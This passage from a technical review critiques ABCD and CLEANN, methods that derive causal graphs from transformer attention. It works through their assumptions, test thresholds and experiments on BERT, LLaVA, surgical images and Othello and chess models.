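| Partial correlation of 1 and 3 given 2 | −0.03 | 0.42 |

The near-independence that produced the chain is gone. ABCD would still report it, because it never uses V.

The assumption is easy to check, since the same forward pass that computes A also computes V. A researcher could estimate C_V from the columns of V and compare it with the identity matrix, or avoid the assumption by correlating the rows of Z directly. But *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2024), which adapts the method to GPT models, again cites the central limit theorem to justify the identity covariance.

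*CLEAR* (Nisimov, Rohekar and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the method for recommendation systems, computes the same matrix AAᵀ but justifies it with an assumption about kernels (functions that measure similarity) instead of an SCM. The kernel assumption suits AAᵀ, which contains the similarities between attention rows, but it is harder to explain why these similarities should behave like correlations between causes and effects.

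### Every covariance fits some causal model

Rohekar and colleagues set C_X equal to C_Z, and they are right that some linear SCM has exactly this covariance. But the same would be true of almost any matrix A. If A is invertible, AAᵀ is a valid covariance matrix, and for every ordering of the tokens some linear SCM reproduces it exactly.

In the three-token example, the order 1, 2, 3 gives

X₂ = 0.47 X₁ + noise,

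X₃ = 0.60 X₂ − 0.03 X₁ + noise.

The reverse order fits equally well:

X₂ = 0.59 X₃ + noise,

X₁ = 0.70 X₂ − 0.04 X₃ + noise.

Both models are guaranteed to fit, because three tokens give each model three covariances to match and three arrow strengths to adjust. Their fit is therefore not evidence that attention has anything to do with causes. The only informative feature is that the arrow between tokens 1 and 3 is close to zero in both models. Evidence for a causal structure would have to come from this kind of sparsity, with many partial correlations near zero in a pattern that the source of the text also has.

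AAᵀ also discards the direction of attention. Suppose there are two tokens, and token 1 attends only to itself while token 2 divides its attention equally between the two. Their correlation is 0.71, and it stays 0.71 if the tokens swap roles. Information moves from token 1 to token 2 in the first case and from token 2 to token 1 in the second, but ABCD treats the two cases alike. This loss of direction follows from working with correlations, and the circles in a PAG correctly show the resulting uncertainty. But it conflicts with the idea that A(i, j) measures the effect of j on i, since an effect has a direction.

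Another difficulty with that idea is that BERT's attention matrices are not triangular in any order, because every token puts some weight on every other. In an acyclic SCM whose variables are all recorded, the matrix of total effects is triangular when causes are ordered before effects. Rohekar and colleagues suggest that latent confounders could explain the difference, because confounders create associations that may require a token to draw on others later in the causal order. But BERT's architecture makes all the weights positive for every input, including any that have no confounders.

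### The test threshold decides the edges

BERT computes its attention weights with the softmax function, which always returns positive values. Every entry of AAᵀ is a sum of products of these weights, so it is also positive. So no two tokens in an unmasked model such as BERT are exactly uncorrelated.

This matters most for arrowheads, because FCI and ICD identify the collider in a source graph 1 → 2 ← 3 from the independence of tokens 1 and 3. With exact tests on AAᵀ, those two tokens would always be dependent, so no learned class could contain this graph. Theorem 1, read strictly, is therefore false for such a source. It can hold at most approximately, with a test that treats small correlations as zero.

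ABCD can still produce arrowheads in this approximate way. Suppose tokens 1 and 3 each have attention weights of 0.98 on themselves and 0.01 on each of the other tokens, and token 2 has the row (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). Tokens 1 and 3 then have a correlation of 0.02, and a partial correlation of −0.36 given token 2. If the independence test treats 0.02 as zero, ABCD returns 1 o→ 2 ←o 3.

The cutoff for "small" depends on the significance level and on n, the number of observations. But an attention matrix has no sampling error, because BERT computes it exactly and running the same input again gives the same numbers.

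Rohekar and colleagues don't specify the sample size n in the 2023 paper or its appendix, where they describe the test only as based on partial correlation. In the GPT paper, they compute p-values with the Fisher z transform, which requires n, and use a significance level of 0.01, but again give no value for n. The documentation of their software, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Causality Lab*, shows a partial correlation test that takes a dataset and a threshold of 0.01. One can get n by counting a dataset's rows, but not from an attention matrix alone.

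One candidate follows from the derivation. If each column of V is a draw of the noise, n is the number of columns, which is 64 per head in the standard smaller version of BERT. These columns are learned projections of one input, not independent samples, so 64 is at best a rough convention. The three-token example shows how much depends on it:

| n | Significance level | z for 1 and 3 | z for 1 and 3 given 2 | Learned PAG |
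|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.3 | Not tested | 1 o→ 2 ←o 3 |
| 64 | 0.01 | 2.5 | Not tested | 1 o→ 2 ←o 3 |
| 64 | 0.05 | 2.5 | −0.3 | 1 o–o 2 o–o 3 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 22.5 | −2.3 | An o–o edge between every pair |

With n = 64, lowering the significance level from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.58, just above the z-statistic of 2.5 for tokens 1 and 3. The algorithm then deletes their edge without conditioning on anything and makes token 2 a collider. In the resulting graph, 1 o→ 2 ←o 3, token 2 causes neither of the others. This contradicts the graph at the 0.05 level, 1 o–o 2 o–o 3, in which token 2 causes at least one of them (leaving selection aside). As n increases, the test eventually detects even the partial correlation of −0.03, and the graph no longer implies any independence.

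An analyst working with real data must also choose a significance level, but a larger sample eventually resolves most borderline cases. Here the analyst chooses n as well, and the attention matrix provides no basis for preferring one value over another. Rohekar and colleagues effectively treat the significance level as adjustable, since their appendix recommends raising it if the search finds no explaining set (the few tokens whose removal changes a prediction). It would help to report at least which edges and marks survive across a range of thresholds. In this example, the edges 1–2 and 2–3 survive in all four rows, but the marks at token 2 do not.

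### What the graph describes

Under Theorem 1, an ABCD graph describes the process that produced the input, not the network's own computation. Rohekar and colleagues also present a corollary, under the same assumptions, that two tokens are separated in the graph over the embeddings exactly when they are separated in the graph over the input. They suggest using this result to reason about conditional independence when neither graph has a causal meaning. Even this more modest use depends on AAᵀ having the right independences.

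Nisimov and colleagues were more cautious in the earlier work on recommenders. They treated the graph as a projection of the model and did not claim that recommenders learn causal graphs. But they also described their graphs as representing user behaviour within the context that attention captures, which leaves it somewhat unclear whether the graphs describe the user or the recommender's representation of the user.

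### Errors the authors acknowledge, and how to find the others

Rohekar and colleagues list two sources of error in ABCD. BERT may predict badly, in which case its attention matrix may be wrong. The causal discovery algorithm may then turn the resulting errors in the correlations into further errors in the graph, as in the examples of FCI with small samples. They regard the second problem as a consequence of the first. They expect ABCD to improve as models and training datasets grow, because they think it would return a perfect result if the network generalised perfectly and the Markov and faithfulness assumptions held.

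That forecast depends on the derivation being right. A larger model may predict hidden tokens better and still have correlated values, positive attention weights and several heads that disagree. It may also do more of its computation in earlier layers, which would make the last attention matrix less informative. Better prediction would help only if it moved AAᵀ towards the covariance of the source, and the toy chain shows that prediction can improve without this happening.

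Training a transformer on sequences from known SCMs and comparing the ABCD graphs with the true ones would test this directly. Something close to this is feasible, since Butkus (2025) trained a GPT-style transformer on text describing linear Gaussian SCMs, the same class of model that ABCD assumes. The network learned to answer counterfactual questions about SCMs for which it had only seen descriptions of noisy interventions. Butkus then decoded the SCM from the residual stream activations, altered it there, and found that the network's output changed as predicted.

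That result gives some support to the idea that a transformer trained only on prediction can represent a causal model. It doesn't support reading one from AAᵀ, because the decoding used the residual stream and the training text was explicitly about causal systems. The experiment also included a known causal graph and an intervention on the representation, two checks that the ABCD paper lacks. Rohekar and colleagues tested their graphs indirectly, by using them to choose which tokens to remove from an input and checking whether BERT's prediction changed.

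## Explaining a review score, a film recommendation and an image description

Rohekar and colleagues use ABCD graphs in an algorithm called CLEANN (Causal Explanations from Attention in Neural Networks). Given one input and the network's prediction, CLEANN looks for an explaining set, a small set of input tokens whose removal changes the prediction. Researchers on recommender systems often use such explanations. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a user who is recommended *John Wick* because they liked *Taken* and *The Equalizer*, and who would otherwise have been recommended *Mean Girls*.

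### The search

For a film recommender, CLEANN works as follows:

1. The network receives the films a user has watched, followed by a mask token, and predicts a film for the masked position.
2. CLEANN puts the predicted film in place of the mask and runs the network again on this imaginary history.
3. It takes the last layer's attention matrix from the second run, converts it into correlations as ABCD does, and learns a PAG in which the predicted film is one of the variables.
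4. It builds a tree with the predicted film at the root and the films that might have influenced it on the branches.
5. It removes films in the tree from the original history and reruns the network, trying single films first, then pairs, and so on. It returns the first set whose removal changes the top recommendation, along with the new recommendation.

Each set must include every film on the path from any of its members to the root. A set of r films can therefore reach at most r steps into the tree, so r is also the search radius.

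For sentiment classification, the root is BERT's class token, an extra token whose final vector the classifier uses to choose a label. This token is already part of the input, but the recommender's attention matrix comes from a run in which the prediction was added to the input. When the network made the recommendation, that position held the mask, and its attention weights may have been different. The graph is therefore only indirect evidence of how the network chose the film.

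### Which tokens count as possible influences

Every token that shares an edge with the prediction is in the tree, whatever the marks on the edge. A more distant token is included if every token between it and the prediction is a collider whose two neighbours on the path have no edge between them. Conditioning on a collider opens the path through it, so the distant token still carries information about the prediction when all the tokens in between are known.

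A token with a bidirected edge (↔) to the prediction can therefore be part of the explanation, even though the edge means that the token does not cause the prediction. Rohekar and colleagues include such tokens because a latent confounder can make them informative. If the same unrecorded taste leads people to watch two films, a recommender can use the first to predict the second, and removing the first from the viewing history may change the recommendation.

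Any edge to the prediction is enough to put a token in the tree, so a circle on that edge makes no difference. Circles do matter on longer paths, because the published definition requires arrowheads at the tokens in between. In the chain 1 o–o 2 o–o 3, with token 3 as the prediction, token 1 is not in the tree, although it causes token 3 through token 2 in some members of the equivalence class. The tree is therefore better described as a set of informative tokens than as a set of possible causes.

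The paper's illustration has the same shape as the running example from the section on FCI, A o→ B ↔ D ←o C, with D as the prediction. CLEANN first removes B and C separately. If neither changes the prediction, it removes {B, C}, then {A, B}, and finally {A, B, C}. It never removes A alone, because A is connected to D only through B.

Stopping at the first success ensures the smallest explaining set among those the tree allows, although Rohekar and colleagues state the claim without that restriction. Suppose the network predicts D in the running example as well as possible from whatever variables remain, and outputs "high" if that prediction is zero or more and "low" otherwise. Let A = −1.2, B = −0.6 and C = 0.1.

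| Removed | Best prediction of D | Value | Does CLEANN try it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | C + (B − A)/2 | 0.4 | – |
| B | C | 0.1 | Yes |
| C | (B − A)/2 | 0.3 | Yes |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A and B | C | 0.1 | Yes |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A | C + B/3 | −0.1 | No |

CLEANN would try all five of its sets and find no explanation, even though removing A alone changes the output to "low". Adding A to {B} doesn't help either, because A was informative about D only in combination with B.

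A chain causes the opposite problem. Suppose a review contains "dull" and "boring", and the learned graph is boring o–o dull o–o class token. While "dull" is in the review, "boring" adds no information about the class. Once CLEANN has removed "dull", "boring" may be enough to keep the label negative, but CLEANN won't try removing both. This happens because the graph describes what happens when other tokens are known, while the search removes them. Rohekar and colleagues recognise that removing tokens alters the graph and give this as a reason for trying several sets, but their algorithm learns the graph only once.

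Rohekar and colleagues don't report how often the search found nothing at first and they had to raise the significance level.

### Film reviews

The largest experiment uses a BERT model trained to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with 25,000 reviews at each of four lengths. Rohekar and colleagues compared CLEANN with two methods from *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (2021). Pure-Attention builds the explaining set directly from the attention weights. Smart-Attention adds a token only if this narrows the score gap between the original prediction and the runner-up. The table gives the mean size of the explaining set, with the standard deviation in brackets.

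| Review length in tokens | Pure-Attention | Smart-Attention | CLEANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.52 (4.34) | 3.62 (2.45) | 2.82 (1.71) |
| 30 | 8.88 (7.59) | 4.63 (3.11) | 3.48 (2.18) |
| 40 | 12.71 (10.30) | 6.03 (3.34) | 3.58 (1.83) |
| 60 | 13.14 (12.47) | 6.41 (4.74) | 3.53 (1.54) |

CLEANN's sets were the smallest at every length, and the differences were statistically significant. The sets also hardly grew at lengths beyond 30 tokens, which Rohekar and colleagues take as a sign that CLEANN keeps finding the few words that dominate the classification.

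The search itself may account for part of this advantage. Pure-Attention keeps every token it adds, including those that had no effect, and a longer review contains more such tokens. CLEANN tests alternative sets of tokens, starting with the smallest. If the class token has ten neighbours, CLEANN can test 10 single tokens, 45 pairs and 120 triples before it moves on to sets of four. Running the same search on the ten tokens with the highest attention weights could separate the graph's contribution from the search's.

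One example in the paper is a negative review that mentions a pizza and a cinema. All three methods chose "bad". The baselines added "pizza" or "cinema", while CLEANN added "but", which follows the positive part of the sentence. Rohekar and colleagues say the baselines' extra words clearly have no influence on the sentiment, but that is a judgement about English rather than about BERT. If removing "bad" alone left the label negative and removing both "bad" and "pizza" made it positive, then "pizza" did influence BERT's output. An explanation that looks implausible to a reader may therefore still describe the network correctly.

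### Film recommendations

The recommender experiment uses BERT4Rec, a BERT-style network, trained on the MovieLens 1M collection of film ratings. CLEANN found a smaller set than Pure-Attention for about 25 per cent of users' sessions and a larger one for 10 per cent, so the sets were the same size for roughly two thirds. In CLEAR, the earlier version of the method, Nisimov and colleagues also learned a separate graph for each session and compared the resulting explanations with those taken directly from attention weights.

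Rohekar and colleagues also looked at which film replaced the original recommendation. Ideally, removing the explaining set would demote only the top film, and the second on the list would take its place. CLEANN's replacements tended to rank higher in the original top five than the baselines' replacements did. This is a sensible test of whether an explanation is specific to one film, but the result also depends on the size of the explaining set, because removing fewer films from a history will usually disturb the rest of the list less.

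Neither attention baseline was the strongest method available. The 2021 paper introduced both for comparison with its own method, ACCENT, and reported that ACCENT did better on two other types of recommender. ACCENT uses influence functions to estimate how the model's scores would change if certain interactions had been missing from its training data. CLEANN instead removes films from the history given to the trained network and leaves the network unchanged. Researchers still used ACCENT in 2025, but Rohekar and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

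Set size can mislead when a method only estimates the effect of a removal. *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022) found that a greedy version of ACCENT's search could produce smaller sets, with potentially higher error rates. CLEANN avoids this risk by running the network on the shortened input before accepting a set.

### What removing tokens confirms

That final run is the most reliable part of CLEANN. It shows that the network gives a different output without these tokens, even if every objection to ABCD in the last section is correct. No hidden common cause can distort the result, because the experimenter decides which tokens are in the input.

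A changed output doesn't establish that the explaining set is "solely responsible" for the prediction, which is how Rohekar and colleagues describe such a set. Several sets may each be enough to change an output, and CLEANN returns the first it finds. Removing words can also leave ungrammatical text unlike anything in the training data, so the label may change partly because the sentence is damaged.

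Rerunning the recommender provides almost no evidence for the graph. Suppose removing B changes the prediction D. CLEANN would have tested B whether the edge was B ↔ D, B → D or B o–o D, and the result is the same in all three cases. A researcher who chose B at random would have got the same result. If the graph is meant to describe why a user chose certain films, rerunning the recommender can't test it.

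Other experiments could show whether the graph contributes anything. One could shuffle the token labels on each learned graph and count how many more sets CLEANN has to try before it succeeds. If it needed few more, the graph would be of little use even as a guide to the search. One could also test missing edges. If the graph describes the network, then in the chain with "dull" and "boring", removing "boring" while keeping "dull" should make little difference to the classifier's score. Rohekar and colleagues report neither test.

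### Image tokens in LLaVA

Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2024) applied CLEANN to LLaVA, a vision-language model that answers questions about images. Their interactive tool, *LVLM-Interpret*, displays attention weights, causal graphs and relevancy maps, which use gradients to measure how much each input token contributes to the output. LLaVA divides an image into a 24 × 24 grid of patches and passes the resulting 576 tokens to a language model along with the question.

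In the image example, LLaVA is asked what colour a man's shirt is and answers that it is yellow. To explain "yellow", the tool selects the 50 image tokens with the highest attention weights for that word in one attention head. It learns a PAG from the last layer's attention matrix and draws the tree around "yellow", with bidirected edges for latent confounders and circles for undetermined marks. The user can widen or narrow the search radius and see the corresponding patches on the image.

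Keeping only 50 tokens makes the graph easier to compute and read, but it makes the other 526 image tokens unrecorded variables. A bidirected edge between two patches of the shirt may therefore represent a third patch that the tool left out. PAGs allow for such omissions, but a user might think the edge shows something more interesting. The selection also relies on raw attention weights, which Rohekar and colleagues criticised because they measure only pairwise association. A token with a low weight can't enter the graph, even if it would be informative when combined with others.

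Stan and colleagues explain that masking an explaining set would change the model's answer, but they don't report doing this for the patches in their example. They did recolour the shirt purple or green, and LLaVA's answer changed to match. When they asked about a garbage truck, LLaVA said that its door was open or closed depending on how they phrased the question, and the relevancy scores were higher for the text than for the image. These results show that LLaVA sometimes relies on the image and sometimes on the wording. Neither result involves the causal graphs, so they give little support to the paper's suggestion that models like LLaVA implicitly learn to represent causal structure.

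### Surgical images

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SurgXBench*, used CLEANN to study why vision-language models perform poorly on images of keyhole surgery. They asked LLaVA which instruments were visible or what action was taking place. For each word of the answer, they used a search radius of 3 to learn graphs from the five attention heads that attended most to image tokens relative to text tokens.

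The paper is unusually specific about the independence test, giving a sample size of n = 128 and a significance level of 10⁻⁵. The 128 matches the number of columns in the value matrix of one LLaVA head, which is the sample-size convention that seemed most natural for BERT in the last section. With these settings, the test treats any correlation below about 0.38 as independence. With n = 1,000, the cutoff would have been about 0.14, and the same attention matrix could have produced a much denser graph.

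In two examples, LLaVA correctly identified a grasper and mistook a hook for a grasper. Text tokens such as "surgical" and "instrument" appeared as direct causes of the answer in the graphs, and most of the image tokens lay outside the relevant areas. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models like LLaVA may rely too much on text, and say that attention weights and CLEANN consistently point to this. Their own figures for the share of text among the influences on six tokens don't agree:

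| Token (some are word fragments) | Text share by attention weight | Text share by CLEANN |
|---|---|---|
| cut | 0.922 | 0.328 |
| yst (from "cystic") | 0.920 | 0.133 |
| plate | 0.918 | 0.240 |
| re (from "retract") | 0.924 | 0.195 |
| cutting | 0.913 | 0.776 |
| gr (from "grasper") | 0.917 | 0.000 |

Text dominates every token when measured by attention weight, but only "cutting" when measured by CLEANN. The published CLEANN shares for text and image add up to more than 1 for "yst" and "plate". The low text shares aren't good evidence that LLaVA relies on the image, because Cheng and colleagues chose the heads for their attention to the image. Some reliance on text is also harmless, since a model that has begun to write "cystic" needs the first letter to continue the word.

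The benchmark does include a masking experiment, but on a different model and with a different method. Cheng and colleagues blacked out the regions that a gradient-based heatmap marked as important to SurgVLP, a model that matches surgical images to captions. The correct description then dropped out of the model's top five in 28.2 per cent of the frames for which it had correctly identified the instrument, action and target. In some of these cases the blacked-out region was irrelevant to the task, which is direct evidence that SurgVLP used the wrong cues. A similar experiment on the patches that CLEANN selected would have shown whether LLaVA also used the wrong cues.

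### A driving agent

In *Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making*, Wan, Li and Kusari (2024) applied ICD to the attention of a simulated driving agent. The agent receives the positions and speeds of its own car and six neighbours, and an attention layer weights them. Wan and colleagues found that lane changes depended on the cars ahead and behind in the target lane, where a human driver would also look.

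This differs slightly from the ABCD procedure because the agent computes attention only for its own car, so each head's matrix has a single row of seven weights. Multiplying that row by its transpose gives one number, not a table of correlations between cars, so learning a graph requires combining several rows. The finding would be easy to test in a simulator by deleting the car behind in the target lane and checking whether the agent still changes lanes the same way.

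### The objection from computing cost

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs*, object that causal explanations of LLaVA take too much computation. They cite Rohekar and colleagues and say that such methods typically intervene on each image patch, which requires 24 × 24 + 1 = 577 runs of the model. Their alternative measures how much the vector that an attention head takes from each position increases the log probability of the predicted word. It needs one run and takes less than two seconds on an A100 GPU.

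The figure of 577 is the wrong count for CLEANN because it describes patch-by-patch intervention. CLEANN needs one run to obtain its graph and one more for each set of tokens it tries, stopping at the first success. It may finish after a few runs if a single patch is enough, but the number rises quickly if larger sets are necessary. Testing every set of up to three tokens takes 175 runs with ten neighbours, and would take 20,875 with all 50 tokens of an LVLM-Interpret graph as neighbours. The objection therefore holds for dense graphs and large explaining sets.

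A method that takes less compute is only preferable if its explanations are at least as good, and Yu and Ananiadou don't compare the quality of their explanations with CLEANN's. They inspected heatmaps for 200 questions about the colour of an animal and found that the highest-scoring patches were on the animal. Average attention was less reliable, and in one case it was higher on a pillow than on the dog in the question. As with "pizza", the model may not have used a patch even if it is in a sensible place. Masking the top patches from each method and comparing how often the answer changes would be a more direct test.

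### Attribution without hidden causes

More recent work on explaining generated text mostly takes the direction of influence from the order of generation instead of inferring it from independences. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) builds a graph in which every edge runs from an earlier token to a later generated one and is weighted by its influence on the prediction. It then combines the weights along all paths to calculate how much each prompt word contributed to the answer. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a similar method for vision-language models, so an image patch can be credited for an answer it affected only through an intermediate reasoning step. CLEANN's tree leaves out tokens that reach the prediction only through a non-collider, so it has no equivalent of such a chain.

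*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) addresses the question that Cheng and colleagues asked about surgery. It scores each generated token by how much the visual evidence affected it, so a low score indicates that the model relied on language patterns.

None of these methods needs circles or bidirected edges, because each describes how a network's output depends on tokens whose order is known. A PAG would have an advantage for studying what produced the input, such as a user's reasons for choosing films.

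## Causal structure in GPT models that play Othello and chess

The BERT studies had no correct graph to check their results against, because nobody can list the causes of each word in a film review. Board games come closer to providing one, because explicit rules determine which moves are legal. In a 2025 conference paper, Rohekar and colleagues adapted ABCD to GPT-type models and applied it to two small networks that predict the next move in Othello and chess. Neither network had access to the rules or the board during training. The researchers asked whether next-token prediction alone had given the networks a "causal world model", meaning an SCM that generates the moves. Their main finding is that the networks choose legal moves more often when their attention matrices give clear-cut results in the independence tests.

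### Rescaling masked attention

Because of the mask, a GPT-type model's attention matrix A is lower triangular, like the matrix of total effects in an acyclic SCM, (I − G)⁻¹. The two matrices still differ on the diagonal. The effects matrix has ones there, while A has each token's attention to itself, which is usually below 1. Rohekar and colleagues therefore divide each row of A by its diagonal entry. Writing D for the diagonal of A, they set

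D⁻¹A = (I − G)⁻¹

and compute the covariance as

C = (D⁻¹A)(D⁻¹A)ᵀ.

Suppose three tokens have the attention rows (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Rescaling turns these into (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0.75, 0.75, 1). Solving for G gives an arrow of strength 1 from token 1 to token 2, an arrow of strength 0.75 from token 2 to token 3, and no arrow from token 1 to token 3. Token 1 still has a total effect of 0.75 on token 3, all of it through token 2.

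If there are no hidden causes, the formula G = I − A⁻¹D gives every arrow and its strength without any independence tests. Learning a PAG is worthwhile here only because some causes may be hidden.

The rescaling also has no effect on the learned graph. Before running any tests, the algorithm converts C into correlations. These are the cosine similarities between the rows of A, which don't change when a row is multiplied by a positive number. The BERT formula, AAᵀ, would therefore give the same correlations, p-values and PAGs.

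Rescaling matters only for interpreting single entries as effects, and it can make those entries strange. Many transformers have an attention sink, a token (often the first) that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. If a token puts a weight of 0.9 on the sink and 0.02 on itself, the sink's effect on that token in D⁻¹A is 45. *C²DLM* (2025) cites the link between attention and covariance but warns that sinks create outliers that make attention harder to interpret.

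Two problems from the BERT version remain: the assumption of uncorrelated values and the positive softmax weights.

### One graph per head

The mask allows a faster version of ICD. The algorithm removes the last token and learns a graph for the shorter sequence. It then puts the token back with an edge to every earlier one and tests only these new edges. A later token can't be an ancestor of an earlier one, so adding it doesn't change the edges or colliders among the earlier tokens.

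Token order also fixes half of the edge marks in advance, because every edge must have an arrowhead at its later token. The published algorithm uses the order to limit the tests but starts each new edge with a circle at both ends. A reader can add the missing arrowheads, so that any remaining circle is at the earlier token.

The algorithm learns a separate PAG for each head in the last attention layer, so it learns eight PAGs per game for the Othello network, which has eight heads. Rohekar and colleagues therefore describe each game as generated by an ensemble of eight SCMs. This fits the architecture, but it is an odd way to describe a game in which two players take turns under one set of rules.

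It is also unclear what the nodes represent. A GPT-type model's output at each position predicts the next token, and Rohekar and colleagues interpret the last layer as capturing the causal structure of these output tokens. For BERT, they assumed that each output vector identifies its token. But if an Othello player chooses at random among ten legal moves, no network can reliably predict the choice, so the output vector cannot identify the next token.

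### Four moves of Othello

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with two white discs, a and d, and two black discs, b and c, in the middle. Rohekar and colleagues illustrate their method with the first four moves of a real game:

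- Move 0: Black flips d.
- Move 1: White flips c.
- Move 2: Black flips a, which is possible because d is now black.
- Move 3: White flips d back, using the disc from move 1.

The learned graph has the arrows 0 → 2, 0 → 3 and 1 → 3. Rohekar and colleagues consider this exactly right because they say move 1 did not depend on move 0, move 2 required move 0, and move 3 required both 0 and 1.

However, move 1 did depend on move 0. Move 0 left a as the only white disc, so White trapped c between a and the disc it placed on move 1. If Black had started by flipping a, White's reply would have been illegal. The rules give Black four opening moves. Two of them leave White the same three replies, and the other two leave three entirely different ones. The first two moves are therefore strongly dependent across games, and an SCM of Othello needs an arrow between them.

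A structural causal model (SCM) of Othello needs an arrow between every pair of moves, since each move occupies a square that neither player can use again. A network that represented this SCM perfectly would produce a graph with every possible edge. But Rohekar and colleagues treat a complete graph without directions as a sign that the network lacks causal knowledge, and their method looks for missing edges.

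Their graph makes more sense as a record of which earlier moves helped make each move legal in this particular game. That is a reasonable meaning of "cause", and they do allow each game its own SCM. But it differs from the definition in which changing a cause changes the distribution of its effect, and it isn't clear why independence tests should recover causes of this kind. Their chess example also mixes two meanings of "cause". One arrow shows that White's first move made a later move possible, and another shows that that move led Black to choose a certain reply.

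The arrows also claim more than the independences can establish. With the order of moves known, the PAG for this pattern is

2 ←o 0 o→ 3 ←o 1.

Each circle allows for a hidden common cause, such as a player's plan. Replacing all three circles with tails, as in the published account of the example, requires assuming that there is no such cause.

### The part of the covariance that comes from hidden causes

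Rohekar and colleagues say that their method works in the presence of latent confounders, but their equation for this case omits the dependence that confounders create. Write M for (I − G)⁻¹, and divide the variables into observed (o) and hidden (h). M_oo contains the effects of the observed variables on one another, and M_oh contains the effects of the hidden variables on the observed ones. Rohekar and colleagues delete the rows and columns of the hidden variables, which gives

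D⁻¹A = M_oo.

The covariance they compute from attention would then be M_oo M_ooᵀ. But the observed variables also contain noise that reaches them from the hidden causes:

X_o = M_oo U_o + M_oh U_h.

If every noise term has variance 1, the observed covariance is

C_o = M_oo M_ooᵀ + M_oh M_ohᵀ.

The second term is the part due to confounding. It follows from the general covariance formula in the same paper, but deleting the hidden columns removes it.

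Suppose two tokens share a hidden cause H, so that X₁ = H + U₁ and X₂ = H + U₂, where H, U₁ and U₂ are independent and have variance 1. Each token then has variance 2, and their correlation is 0.5. Neither token affects the other, so M_oo is the identity matrix. According to the published equation, each token should attend only to itself, and the algorithm would find no edge between them despite their correlation.

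This happens in general, at least when the hidden variables have no causes, as Rohekar and colleagues assume. M_oo is then the effects matrix of the same SCM with its hidden causes removed. If attention matched M_oo exactly, error-free tests could never produce a bidirected edge, because the results would always fit a graph without hidden causes. In the example from the section on FCI, A o→ B ↔ D ←o C, the edge between B and D would disappear.

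A more charitable interpretation is that the network learns an attention matrix whose rows reproduce the full observed covariance C_o. Like every covariance matrix, C_o can be written as LLᵀ with L triangular, and in many cases L has no negative entries, as an attention matrix requires. The table compares the two interpretations for the two-token example.

| | Hidden rows and columns deleted | Full covariance reproduced |
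|---|---|---|
| Attention rows | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0.37, 0.63) |
| Entry of D⁻¹A for token 1 on token 2 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Correlation | 0 | 0.5 |
| Edge, given token order | None | 1 o→ 2 |

On the charitable interpretation, the algorithm can detect hidden causes. In the running example, it could recover B ↔ D from an attention matrix with suitable weights. But attention could then no longer be said to measure effects. In the table, D⁻¹A has 0.58 for the effect of token 1 on token 2, when the true effect is zero. The value vectors would also no longer correspond to the noise terms of the SCM. Someone would still have to explain why next-move training should produce this particular matrix.

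The experiments cannot show which interpretation is right. In the test games, a program chose each move at random from the legal ones, and the legal moves depend only on earlier moves. These games had no plans or other hidden common causes, so a correct graph of them would have no bidirected edges. Human games do have such causes, but Rohekar and colleagues didn't check their graphs against known ones.

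### A confidence score from p-values

To compare attention matrices, Rohekar and colleagues needed a measure of how clearly each one represents a causal graph. They couldn't calculate how likely a game is given its graph, so they built a score from the p-values of the independence tests. At their significance level of α = 0.01, a p-value of at least 0.01 counts as independence and a smaller one as dependence. The score is

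R = H_ind − H_dep,

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the p-values in a group are spread out.

When two variables are truly independent, p-values from repeated samples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so H_ind should be high. When variables are clearly dependent, p-values cluster near 0, so H_dep should be low. For example, with each group sorted into four bins and entropy measured in bits, R is 2 − 0 = 2 if the "independent" p-values fill the bins evenly and the "dependent" ones all fall into one. In the opposite case, R is −2.

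This reasoning does not hold for an attention matrix. P-values spread evenly under independence because of sampling error, which an attention matrix does not have. In the three-token chain above, the partial correlation of tokens 1 and 3 given token 2 is exactly 0, so its p-value is 1. If a larger matrix represented a graph just as exactly, with strong dependences everywhere else, all its "independent" p-values would be 1 and fall into one bin. H_ind would then be 0 and R could not be above 0, even though a noisier version of the same matrix could score 2.

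R also depends on how many independences the algorithm finds, because a few p-values can't fill many bins. A high score doesn't mean that the graph is correct, since the formula doesn't compare the graph with the rules of the game.

### Legal moves and confidence

The eight-layer Othello network comes from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), and the 12-layer chess network comes from *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021). Both were trained on games that people played to win. Rohekar and colleagues report training sets of about 132,000 Othello games and 2.9 million chess games, but the original papers imply smaller numbers. Li and colleagues collected 140,526 championship games and trained on 80 per cent of them, about 112,000. Toshniwal and colleagues started from a database of 2.9 million games but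 trained on at most 200,000.

Rohekar and colleagues generated 1,000 random legal test games of each kind, and used 10,000 for chess sequences of up to 15 moves, where errors are rare. They wanted games unlike the training data so that memorised patterns would be less useful. Random play is only one way to get such games, and *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark for tracking the board, points out that it also changes their length.

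The Othello network's top-ranked move was legal 95 per cent of the time, about the same as the 94.8 per cent that Li and colleagues measured on championship games. The rate was lower in the middle of the game, at 88 per cent after 15 moves. The analysis covers Othello sequences of 10 to 30 moves and chess sequences of 10 to 40.

Rohekar and colleagues first asked which independence tests make R informative. At six sequence lengths (15, 17, 20, 22, 25 and 30 moves), they compared the average R before legal and illegal choices.

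| Tests included in R | Lengths with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| No conditioning | 20 |
| Exactly one token in the conditioning set | 17 |
| Both of the above | 17, 20 |
| All tests used to learn the graph | 15, 17, 20, 22 |

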